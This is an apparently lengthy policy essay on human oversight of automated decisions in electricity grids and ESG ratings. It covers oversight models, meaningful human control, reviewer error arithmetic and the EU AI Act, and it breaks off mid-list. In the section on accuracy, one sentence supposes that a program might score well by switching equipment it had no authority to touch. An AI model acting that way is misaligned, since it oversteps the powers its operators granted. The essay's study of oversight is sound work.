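# Human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions in energy optimisation and ESG

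## Automated decisions in energy and ESG, and the kinds of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, change or stop what an automated system does. In the energy sector, automated systems forecast how much electricity people will use, help choose which power stations run, adjust heating and cooling, and switch household devices on and off. In environmental, social and governance (ESG) work, they gather data about companies, score them, and help investors choose among them. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data, and others follow rules written by engineers. For both kinds, someone has to determine which decisions a person should be able to change, and whether that person could do so in practice.

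### What the software is for

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment, so operators plan ahead. They forecast demand and the likely output from wind and sun, then schedule generation by choosing which plants run, and at what output, to meet the forecast cheaply without overloading any line. Much of this choosing is done by an optimiser, a program that searches for the plan that minimises or maximises a formula called the objective function. The formula determines how the program trades one aim against another. People write it, and the optimiser ignores whatever they leave out. For example, if the formula covers fuel but not wear, the optimiser will wear out machinery to save a little fuel.

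Similar programs run large buildings, where they mostly balance the energy bill against occupants' comfort. Others manage demand response, which means changing electricity use when the grid operator asks or in response to prices. The standard example is an electric car that charges at three in the morning instead of six in the evening.

ESG work begins with data such as fuel bills, accident records, pay figures and supplier questionnaires, which companies use to write public reports. Rating firms combine these reports with news and their own estimates to produce an ESG rating, a score or opinion on a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. Fund managers then screen their investments, excluding or favouring companies based on their rating or line of business, such as coal mining. If a program misreads one emissions figure at the start, a fund may drop the company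 even if everyone in between follows the procedure correctly.

### From informing to acting alone

A system may inform, recommend, act unless someone stops it, or act alone.

An example of informing comes from Britain, where the startup Open Climate Fix combined weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings to predict solar output for the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's grid. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), an independent review for the British government found that this halved the forecasting errors and saved £30 million a year in reserve costs, the price of holding spare capacity ready in case the forecast is wrong. The forecast itself switches nothing on or off. An ESG counterpart would be a program that reads several hundred company reports and lays out the emissions figures in a table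 for an analyst. (The ESG cases in this group are illustrations, not particular products.)

A recommending system goes further and proposes an action. When part of the network is congested, an operator today may order a wind farm to cut its output. A recommending system would show the operator that order to accept or refuse. The ESG equivalent is a draft rating that takes effect once an analyst signs it.

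Some systems act unless a person stops them, so the person's silence counts as consent. For example, a charging service delays a car's charging until night unless the owner presses a button to charge immediately. A screening program removes a company from a fund at the next rebalancing unless the fund manager objects within two days.

Systems that act without human approval are older than AI. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, too fast for an engineer to approve. An ESG system that acted without approval would read a news story about a company's chemical spill, lower the company's score and send the new score to clients within minutes.

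The same output can move between these groups without any change to the software, because its group depends on how the output is used. A demand forecast that feeds straight into an automatic scheduler does more than inform. An ESG rating is formally an opinion, but if a fund's rules exclude every company below a certain rating, the rating in effect decides which companies are excluded. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly about credit scores in a case on the German agency SCHUFA. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the court held that producing a score can itself amount to an automated decision.

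### Which decisions are high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes if an error in it could cause serious, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm. Four tests help to identify such decisions: how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to catch the error before it causes harm. The time available affects whether a person could prevent the harm, and therefore what kind of oversight is possible, but not how bad the harm would be.

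The table applies the tests to four ordinary decisions. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Severity of an error | People affected | Reversibility | Time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of tomorrow's demand | Usually extra cost, rarely a shortage | Everyone on the grid, mostly through bills | High: operators can revise the forecast and call on reserve | Hours |
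| Power cut to one district | From spoiled food to danger for people on medical equipment | Thousands | Partial: power returns, some harm remains | Seconds to minutes |
| Boiler setting in one home | Discomfort, or illness if a resident is frail | One household | High: someone can change it back | Hours |
| Exclusion of a company from a fund | Lost investment and some damage to reputation | The company and the fund's savers | Partial: the fund can buy back in, at a cost | Days to weeks |

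The power cut is high-stakes on every count. The forecast affects everyone, but its stakes are usually lower because reserve capacity can keep the power on when the forecast is wrong. Better solar forecasts saved £30 million, which suggests that forecasting errors normally raise costs rather than cause power cuts. On a cold, windless evening when little reserve is left, the same error is much more serious.

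The boiler setting usually matters little in a single home, but the program that picks it may run in very many homes. If it sent the same wrong setting to, say, 100,000 homes in January, some of the residents would be old or ill, and the jump in demand would also affect the grid. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) makes a similar point about electric cars, where one decision about when to charge a fleet affects the balance of the whole system, the capacity of local wires and the wholesale price at once. Anyone who applies the tests should therefore count every copy of a decision that the same software makes. This includes the fund exclusion, because one fund's sale may hardly affect a large company, but dozens of funds may rely on the same rating. In this case there are days to review the decision, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not doing so.

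The law has its own definitions of high risk, and they do not follow these four tests exactly.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual names for the forms of oversight appear in a European Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* sets them out for lawyers. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits the system is used, without watching each decision.

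Keeping a human in the loop takes time on every case, so the total grows with the number of cases. According to the UK government, the number of instructions that NESO's control room issues to balance the grid rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. If a person had to approve each one and took thirty seconds, an illustrative figure, the approvals would take nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. Thirty seconds is also a short time to assess an instruction to a power station. *In Principle* acknowledges that real human awareness of what a system is doing may slow some systems or even halt them.

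A human on the loop doesn't approve each decision but has to pay attention throughout, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. New Energy World, the Energy Institute's magazine, notes that automation in high-risk industries moves people from doing a task to monitoring it, which is often harder. Baum and Laux trace this observation to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which describes how monitors get less practice and are less engaged, yet have to take over at the worst moment. An override is a human action that replaces or cancels the system's output. If the person stops the system altogether, they need a fallback, which is a safe mode of operation to use in its place. A building can fall back on a fixed thermostat, but a fallback is harder to provide for a grid that depends on thousands of automatic adjustments an hour.

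A human in command does most of the work early, by choosing the task and setting the limits, and then checks from time to time that the results are acceptable. In Principle gives the example of a system that sets pay rises, where the overseer ignores individual awards and checks only that the overall pattern meets some standard of parity. A building manager does much the same by setting a minimum and maximum temperature and leaving the rest to the software. This kind of oversight takes little human time per decision, but a wrong decision within the limits takes effect without anyone reviewing it.

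### Making a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux think the picture of a loop hides the main difference between human roles, and they replace it with the causal question of whether the process could produce a decision without the person. If it could not, the person helps to make the decision, and the role is constitutive. If the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or replace one, the role is corrective. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

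The difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing them to object matters when the person is late or distracted. If a program proposes to cut a wind farm's output to relieve an overloaded line while the engineer on duty is on the telephone, the line stays overloaded under an approval rule. Under a rule that gives the engineer one minute to object, the output falls, whether or not the cut is right. A scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places these two arrangements at levels 5 and 6, as if the step between them were like any other. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels. The wind farm example supports them, because the engineer's silence blocks the cut under the first rule and allows it under the second.

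Neither default is safer in every case. Delaying a fund exclusion by a week normally does little harm, so it makes sense to require approval. With an overloaded line, delay may cause a power cut, so a system that acts within firm limits may be safer than one that waits for approval.

Correction can also come at different times. A person watching live may stop the current decision. A person who reviews the logs weekly can change how the system behaves afterwards, but cannot restore the supply a district has already lost. A person can also correct the system in advance, by setting limits and revising them based on results. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. A driver could not step in fast enough, but might adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. They class this as an "anticipatory" form of human on the loop. Human in command seems a plainer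 name, since nobody is watching when the car brakes.

Baum and Laux's most contestable claim is that oversight proper is always corrective. They argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process that produces the decisions, and may click for years without judging anything. That would be nominal oversight, which exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes. In their sense, an overseer has the preparation and the position to intervene and substantially reduce the risk. Ordinary usage also counts a thoughtful approver as an overseer, which seems reasonable because refusing approval changes the outcome as surely as a veto does. Still, the stricter definition brings out a conflict of roles, since an analyst who built a rating with the help of software is badly placed to check it. Baum and Laux accept that one person must sometimes do both jobs, and suggest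 that someone at another level of the organisation should then review the pattern across many decisions.

They add a test of independence, which is whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. A grid engineer with separate meter readings could, but one whose whole view of the network comes from the program under review could not, even without automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it). The UK government lists this among the risks of more autonomous grids, where an operator may stay formally responsible for security while an AI system processes thousands of variables a second.

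### How far the sector uses AI in 2026

Most of that autonomy is still some way off. The most direct recent evidence for Britain comes from *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026). Lucy Yu is the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy and led the review that reported the savings from better solar forecasts. The interim plan draws on four roundtables, more than 40 interviews and two surveys with around 80 responses between them (one of technology providers and research organisations, the other of utilities and network companies). The most prominent uses were grid operation, equipment maintenance, network planning and energy market support. Yu calls the use of AI "partial rather than systemic" and judges that letting grid functions run automatically within set limits is neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world.

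Eighty responses are not many, some came from firms with AI to sell, and the plan gives no count of the respondents who named each use. Centrum.cz's *AI může v sítích uvolnit místo pro další stovky gigawattů* reports firmer numbers from an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey of transmission and distribution operators, in which 70% of the companies make extensive use of AI in maintenance and 23% in real-time operation. This gap fits the tests of high stakes rather well, because an engineer usually has time to check a mistaken maintenance warning but may not have time to check a mistaken switching order. The Czech report attributes the slower uptake in live operation to cost, data quality, cyber security and the need to verify how an algorithm will behave in an emergency. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes another IEA report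 from 2026 with a similar finding, that the energy sector is still struggling to adopt AI tools.

Companies seem to want people in charge of slower decisions too. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) records discussions that the British energy regulator held on AI in investment planning, and their main lesson was that people should lead and AI should assist. (That was the upshot of the discussions, and Ofgem has yet to turn it into policy.)

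The evidence for ESG is thinner and rests more on opinion. edie's *AI in ESG* cites a 2024 Salesforce survey of 452 sustainability professionals, of whom 58% expected AI's benefits for the climate to outweigh its risks, but that figure does not measure use. A more telling remark in the same article comes from Ian Ellison of the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, who says that AI shifts the human role to the beginning and end of the work. People ask the question and make the decision, and the software shortens the research in between. The software may misread an emissions figure during that research, and the person making the decision would then see the error only as a number in a finished table.

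## Arguments for keeping humans in charge of consequential decisions, and the objections

A fund manager who receives a finished table containing a wrong emissions figure makes the final decision but has no way of seeing the mistake. Whether she should have that authority depends on its purpose. Advocates of human authority give five main reasons for it. Some require a person to be involved when the decision is made, while others require only that a person wrote the rules in advance.

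One example will serve for most of them. When the supply of electricity suddenly falls short of demand, a grid operator may shed load, which means cutting off some customers on purpose so that the whole network does not collapse. Suppose that software chooses which districts lose power, and that one evening it cuts off a district with a care home in it. (This case is invented, here and wherever it returns.)

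### Someone has to answer for the harm

When a decision seriously harms people, somebody owes them an explanation and, if there was fault, should bear the blame. Software can do neither, because penalties have no effect on it and it belongs to no community that could hold it to account. If both premises hold, every high-stakes decision needs a person who can answer for it.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes three senses in which a person can be responsible for a decision. They are accountable if blame or punishment would be fair, and answerable if they can explain why the decision went as it did. The decision is attributable to them if it expresses their own values. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary personnel manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited but opaque hiring program, with no means of knowing that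 it is biased against Black women. Herbert is not responsible in any of the three senses. He can explain why he trusted the program, but not why it turned the applicant down. An engineer who accepts a list of districts from an opaque load-shedding program is in much the same position, so her signature on the list doesn't give a care home in one of those districts anyone who can answer for the decision.

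Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to be held responsible, however little control that person had. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main energy case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators also had to infer the level of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full. They thought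 there was too much water and switched off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

Press coverage concentrated on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she argues that this account leaves out the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, the corners cut in the testing procedure to save money, and the designers of the control room.

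She finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. An energy company could easily create the same arrangement by buying software whose contract makes the control room responsible for "final review".

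A few famous accidents and their press coverage can't show how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, overdosed patients in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. Still, her cases rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which any named person is enough.

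### Meaningful human control, and a decision to cut power

The argument requires someone with enough understanding and power, but that person may work far from the control room. The most developed account of what counts as "enough" came from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

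Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes behaviour that varies with the controller's reasons from control in the engineer's sense, which is a causal connection between controller and machine, such as a steering wheel provides. The test for tracking is what the system would have done if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. The program gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

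Suppose the grid operator's policy is to spare people whose health depends on electricity. The load-shedding program tracks that reason only if it would cut power to another district because a care home is in this one, and would stop sparing this district if the home closed. A program that selects districts only by megawatts doesn't track the reason, even on an evening when it happens to cut off no care homes. Neither does a program that relies on a list of protected addresses from last spring, if the home opened in the summer. A program that learned from past power cuts might rely on a pattern that only correlates with medical need. Hospitals use a lot of electricity at night, so the program might spare every district with a high night load, including one with a large bakery, and cut off a small clinic.

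Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the list of protected addresses is updated only once a year, but assumes that the control room checks it. The control room manager knows that she will have to answer for any power cut, but believes that the list is live. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so the tracing requirement is not met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. They add that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. In this example, the manager should have asked about the list before her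 first shift, and the supplier should have made the answer easy to find.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, software that sheds load in half a second with nobody watching can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right facts and someone involved in designing or deploying it understands it and accepts responsibility. An engineer who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no such control. They also suggest changing the surroundings, for example by building separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A grid company could put hospitals on their own circuits so that the software can't cut them off.

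Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee a good decision. A company that knowingly programmed its system to spare the rich districts would satisfy both conditions, and would clearly be to blame. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons the system should track.

### Trade-offs between cost, carbon, comfort and security

No energy system can be the cheapest, cleanest, most comfortable and most secure at once, so running one involves trade-offs. Measurement can establish how much carbon a colder office saves, but how much discomfort that saving justifies is a value judgement. If such judgements belong to the people who live with the results, or to their representatives, then people, not software, should make them.

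Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, warn that without human oversight, an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if doing so would maximise the grid's performance. The system's calculation could be correct, but the quantity it maximises would not account for who gets cold.

One objection is that software could learn what people want. It could infer from surveys and thermostat settings how much comfort people will trade for money, then apply the result more consistently than a tired engineer. This is a good objection for a single household, where a well-designed heating controller may predict its owner's habits better than the owner can. Across many households, however, preferences conflict. A frail tenant wants warmth, the landlord who pays the bill wants savings, and future generations can't express their preferences through surveys or thermostats.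 Any rule for combining these interests is itself a value choice, so people would still have to choose the rule even if software made the individual decisions.

Kozlovski raises a deeper difficulty, called reasons underdetermination. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but don't make them equally good either. The standard example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer ought to settle the matter, but for most people facing that choice it wouldn't. Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases. One view is that the comparison is vague, and that one may arbitrarily adopt a more precise version of it. Another, which Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it.

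This supports the value-choice argument, because a program that returns a single best plan may hide that the reasons allowed several. It is also a problem for tracking, because a program that responds perfectly to reasons still has no answer if the relevant reasons favour neither the northern district nor the southern one. Kozlovski examines several proposed remedies. One is to fix moral boundaries in advance for what the system considers, but hard cases remain inside the boundaries. Another is to rank reasons by how close they are to the immediate action, so that a passenger's wish to steer gives way to the general aim of safety. This could settle the hard cases if every reason had a numerical score, but that assumes all reasons can be measured on a common scale, which is in doubt.

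Grid companies have a simpler solution, which is to rotate power cuts between districts. If nothing favours north over south, a published rota is fair without treating either district as less important. Someone still has to decide to adopt the rota. The argument is a reason for people to set the objective function and its limits (human in command, in the terms used earlier), but not for an engineer to approve each power cut. It also applies to an ESG score that combines carbon emissions with accident records, where different raters choose different weights.

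### Conditions missing from the training data

The argument from competence is that people should have authority in unfamiliar situations because they can reason from general knowledge, while a model that learns from data is most reliable in conditions like those it learned from. The worst energy emergencies are rare, so the data contain few of them. Of the five arguments, this one depends most on facts about present technology.

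RAND's researchers share the concern and warn of erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that are poorly represented in training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that, in a new situation, a system may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Such failures are especially dangerous in electricity systems, because other infrastructure depends on them and a small failure can spread far from where it began. Sharma and Pursiainen reason from existing research and safety standards and did not test any systems, so their paper explains why the danger is plausible but does not measure it.

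But people also perform worse in emergencies, and Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that under stress they misjudge more, attend to less and tolerate less complexity. The operators at Three Mile Island were in an unfamiliar situation when they switched off the pumps, which the automatic system had been right to start. So it would be unfair to compare a machine in a crisis with a person at their best.

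Their reply is to divide the work by speed and consequence. Automation handles balancing that has to happen in milliseconds, because people are too slow, but it operates within fixed safety limits and with fallback mechanisms. During steady operation, a person monitors the system and can take over. Restoring service after a failure requires human approval. In a large crisis, people set the goals and limits, since the choices may be political and ethical as well as technical. The system may have to switch between these arrangements during the same event.

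This division seems right for load shedding, where the first cut may have to happen at once but the order in which districts get power back can wait for a person. It depends on a person or the program detecting that conditions have become unusual. If the program doesn't detect this, it won't hand over, and if it hands over only when it can no longer control the system, the engineer will be in much the same position as the Air France pilots. The argument therefore supports human authority where people have practised and have minutes to think. A simple automatic safeguard that doesn't depend on the learned model is the better precaution where there are only seconds.

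### The right to contest a decision

Any general rule will sometimes be wrong about a particular case, and the person affected often knows why. A household may have a dialysis machine that the electricity supplier has no record of, and a company may know that a rating program read its emissions in kilograms instead of tonnes. If people are entitled to have such errors corrected, someone with the power to change the decision has to listen to them.

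Human oversight often neglects the people affected by a decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on the subject for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. The paper isn't about energy, but the criticism applies to a control room where the engineer can override the program but an affected care home has no way to telephone the engineer.

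Ji also reviews work on recourse, the ability of affected people to get an unfavourable automated decision reversed. Early work used counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have needed to be different for them to get another result. Later researchers added that the change must be within the person's control, be realistically achievable, and cause the result to change. Telling a company that it would have stayed in a fund if it had belonged to another industry meets none of these conditions, but telling it which missing audit lowered its score may meet all three.

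An appeal can correct a fund exclusion, but it comes too late to help someone whose medical device lost power during a cut. Appeals also depend on people knowing that a program made the decision and having the time and confidence to object. People must therefore be able to contest fast decisions before they are made, through a register of medical equipment that households can correct or a public consultation on the order of cuts.

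When a household objects that the program lacked a fact, letting them add it through a form and running the program again would often be quicker and better than having a human hear the objection. But a household may accept every fact and object to the rule, for instance because the program counts a dialysis machine and ignores a frightened child with a disability. The program can only apply the rule again, so someone with authority over the rule has to consider whether it is a good one. Ji goes further and notes that recourse usually begins once the target is fixed, so it helps people reach a result the system has defined without letting them question the definition.

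### One error in many places

Copies of the same program make the same mistake when they receive the same input, while separate people make different mistakes at different times. An error in widely used software can therefore do damage everywhere it runs before anyone reacts, so people outside the software should be able to stop it.

Errors that happen together can make a blackout much more likely, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 control rooms each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day, and the grid has enough reserve to absorb five such errors at once. If the errors are independent, there will be one a day on average, and six or more will coincide on about one day in 1,900. Now suppose all 100 rooms follow a single program that is wrong on 1% of days. The average is still one error a day, but all the rooms are wrong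 together on one day in 100, which makes a blackout about nineteen times as likely.

The evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI. This happened because operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to, and not because of copies of the same error. The simulations therefore show a related but different danger, that individually sensible programs can cause trouble in combination.

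Human errors aren't fully independent either. Engineers with the same training and the same manual will make some of the same mistakes, and if they all accept what the program proposes, 100 reviewers add no independence. One correction can also repair every copy of a program overnight, while retraining 100 engineers takes months. A company that wanted variety could run a second program from another supplier.

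These points are fair, and they narrow the argument. It supports having independent information, a way to stop every copy of the program at once, and a fallback for when someone does, but not assigning a reviewer to each copy. It makes sense for a person to control the stop, since an automatic one may use the same data as the program and so miss the same problems.

### The case against the human reviewer

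Green (2021) criticises human oversight as governments actually require it. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rest on an assumption nobody had checked, namely that people can do the overseeing. The evidence, he argues, suggests that they mostly can't, and that when they override an algorithm they often make the result worse. (The experiments on reviewers get a section of their own later.)

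On this account, ineffective oversight does more damage than wasting effort, because it can put into use a system that would otherwise have been refused. If a public body proposed to let a flawed program decide alone, people would object. When it adds a human reviewer, the objections soften and the program goes into use. The reviewer fails to catch the flaws, so the harm happens anyway, but now the public body can point to the safeguard and the supplier can point to the reviewer. The reviewer then takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. In a press item listed by the Ford School (2025), the public policy school where Green teaches, he gives the mundane explanation that overseers fail because they have many cases and little time.

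He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. Second, the public must be able to review the justification and must approve it democratically before the agency may go ahead. A network company that wanted software to choose which districts lose power would then have to test its engineers against realistic errors before relying on their oversight, and the regulator would probably have to stand in for the public vote.

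Green's case seems strong against a requirement that merely says "a human must review the output", but it is weaker against human authority in general, because his own remedy has people decide whether and how to use the system. That remedy also requires democratic approval, which takes time, and someone still has to monitor the software because it changes after approval.

Other sceptics say that human review does harm directly. Whether it does can be worked out from a few quantities. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, and a false override is a correct output that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one. Write *e* for the system's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer falsely overrides. If all errors do equal harm, review reduces the number of errors only when

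*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In another invented example, a program makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 40% of them, or 8. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about 10 new errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 22. If a better version of the program makes only 5 errors, the same reviewer catches 2 but still adds about 10, raising the total from 5 to about 13. To reduce the better program's errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly override less than about 0.2% of its correct decisions.

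Delay adds to the harm, since an overloaded line may fail while the engineer reads the screen. Limiting automation also means losing some of its benefits. RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that automatic control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings reduced average costs by around 10% and more than doubled energy reserves, which could prevent a power cut.

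The calculation ignores how much harm each error does, which matters a great deal for high-stakes decisions because errors rarely do equal harm. If one of the 8 errors the reviewer caught would have blacked out a hospital, and the 10 false overrides each cost a few hundred pounds, the review was worth having. So the sceptics are right about a reviewer who gives every decision the same modest attention, but their case is weaker against one who sees only the decisions that could go badly wrong and has time to examine them.

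### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

The argument that humans should stay in charge because they are more competent should weaken as systems improve. If a program handled storms and cascading failures better than trained engineers did, the engineers' skill would no longer be a reason to leave those decisions to them. Such a program looks distant for now, if Yu is right that automatic grid operation is not yet mature anywhere.

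How close a system has come depends on the success rate the tester requires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program for restoring power gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and that one wrong step makes the whole job fail. It will finish a 69-step job about half the time. If the operator wants it to succeed in 80% of cases, the job can have only 22 steps, and for 99% it can have only one. A supplier and a sceptic could therefore describe the same program very differently without either lying. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a decision that could black out a city.

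A track record is harder to interpret when the conditions it covers are rare. A program that fails in one emergency out of four has roughly a 6% chance of handling ten in a row correctly, so ten successes are weak evidence that it is safe. The same is true of an engineer, but engineers can usually explain what they did, which gives others something to check besides the score. Accuracy on a set task also reveals little about whether a capable program will stay within the powers its operators gave it. For example, a program might score very well by switching equipment it had no authority to touch.

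Even if all these doubts were settled and a program were more accurate than its overseer in every condition, the argument from value choices would still hold, because someone would have to choose what the program should aim for. The argument from answerability would hold too, because even an excellent program will sometimes cut off a care home, and the residents' families will want an explanation from a person who understands how it happened. The right to contest decisions would also remain, though appeals on points of fact would succeed less often.

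The argument from repetition would partly hold. Greater accuracy makes shared errors rarer, but it may also persuade more companies to use the same program, so that each error does more damage. It would still be worth having someone with separate information who can stop all the copies, provided that they rarely do so by mistake and have a safe fallback.

None of this would bring back routine approval of each decision. If the program is more accurate than a reviewer who sees the same data, having that reviewer check every case will probably add errors, as the calculation above suggests. But a less accurate person can still improve the result if they know something the program doesn't. For example, an engineer who is worse than the program at nearly everything can still be right about the northern district after hearing by phone that a care home has just opened there.

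## What the law and energy regulators require

An engineer who hears by phone that a care home has opened can act on this only if the software lets her overrule it and her employer has authorised her to do so. The EU's AI Act makes both conditions legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which excludes much energy software. In North America, binding grid standards require certified people in the control room, whatever software they use. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem applies its existing licence conditions to AI and also issues advice.

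The AI Act and the North American standards are binding, and companies that break them can be fined. The official guidelines on interpreting the Act, the British guidance and an American-led guide to AI in industrial equipment are advisory, but a regulator may consider them when judging whether a company acted responsibly.

### Annex III and the safety component

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the load-shedding example, the software supplier is the provider and the grid company is the deployer. A grid company that builds its own program is both.

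The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a decision. A protective relay that opens a circuit at a fixed current doesn't infer anything, so it falls outside the Act however dangerous its failure would be.

Energy software usually becomes high-risk through point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), says three conditions must all hold. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the system must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity". Member states designate these entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law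 on protecting essential services.

The requirement for a designated entity rests on an interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). As a result, the same program can be high-risk at one network company but not at another. The supplier may not know which applies, because a company need not reveal that it has been designated. Under the draft, a critical entity can deal with this by requiring compliance in its purchasing contract, without giving the reason. Generators, network operators, storage firms and companies that run demand response can be critical entities. Safety components in nuclear energy production are outside the draft's electricity category because other law covers nuclear plants, so Annex III would not apply to an accident like Three Mile Island.

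The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property. The new text adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

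The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that the test of consequences can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. If the heating program in the earlier example of 100,000 homes existed only to save money, it would have no safety function, but a fault could leave frail people cold in January, so it arguably qualifies under this test. The supplier would reply that each home's own thermostat prevents this. The argument would also fail unless the program served the electricity or heating supply and its user was a critical entity.

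Under the draft guidelines' narrow reading of the definition, a safety component in critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for instance by detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another safety system. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that stakeholders and researchers often complain that the definition is too narrow and leaves out promising uses such as managing customers' demand. The article does not cover the July amendment, but the new exclusion for performance optimisation gives critics further grounds for this complaint.

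ESG ratings of companies are not on the Annex III list. Several entries concern the evaluation of "natural persons", meaning human beings, and the European Commission explains that those entries don't cover software that assesses only companies, such as a program that judges a firm's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. The Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to an analyst who signs a draft company rating, though the EU has a separate law on ESG raters.

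### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system that matches an entry in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
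- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

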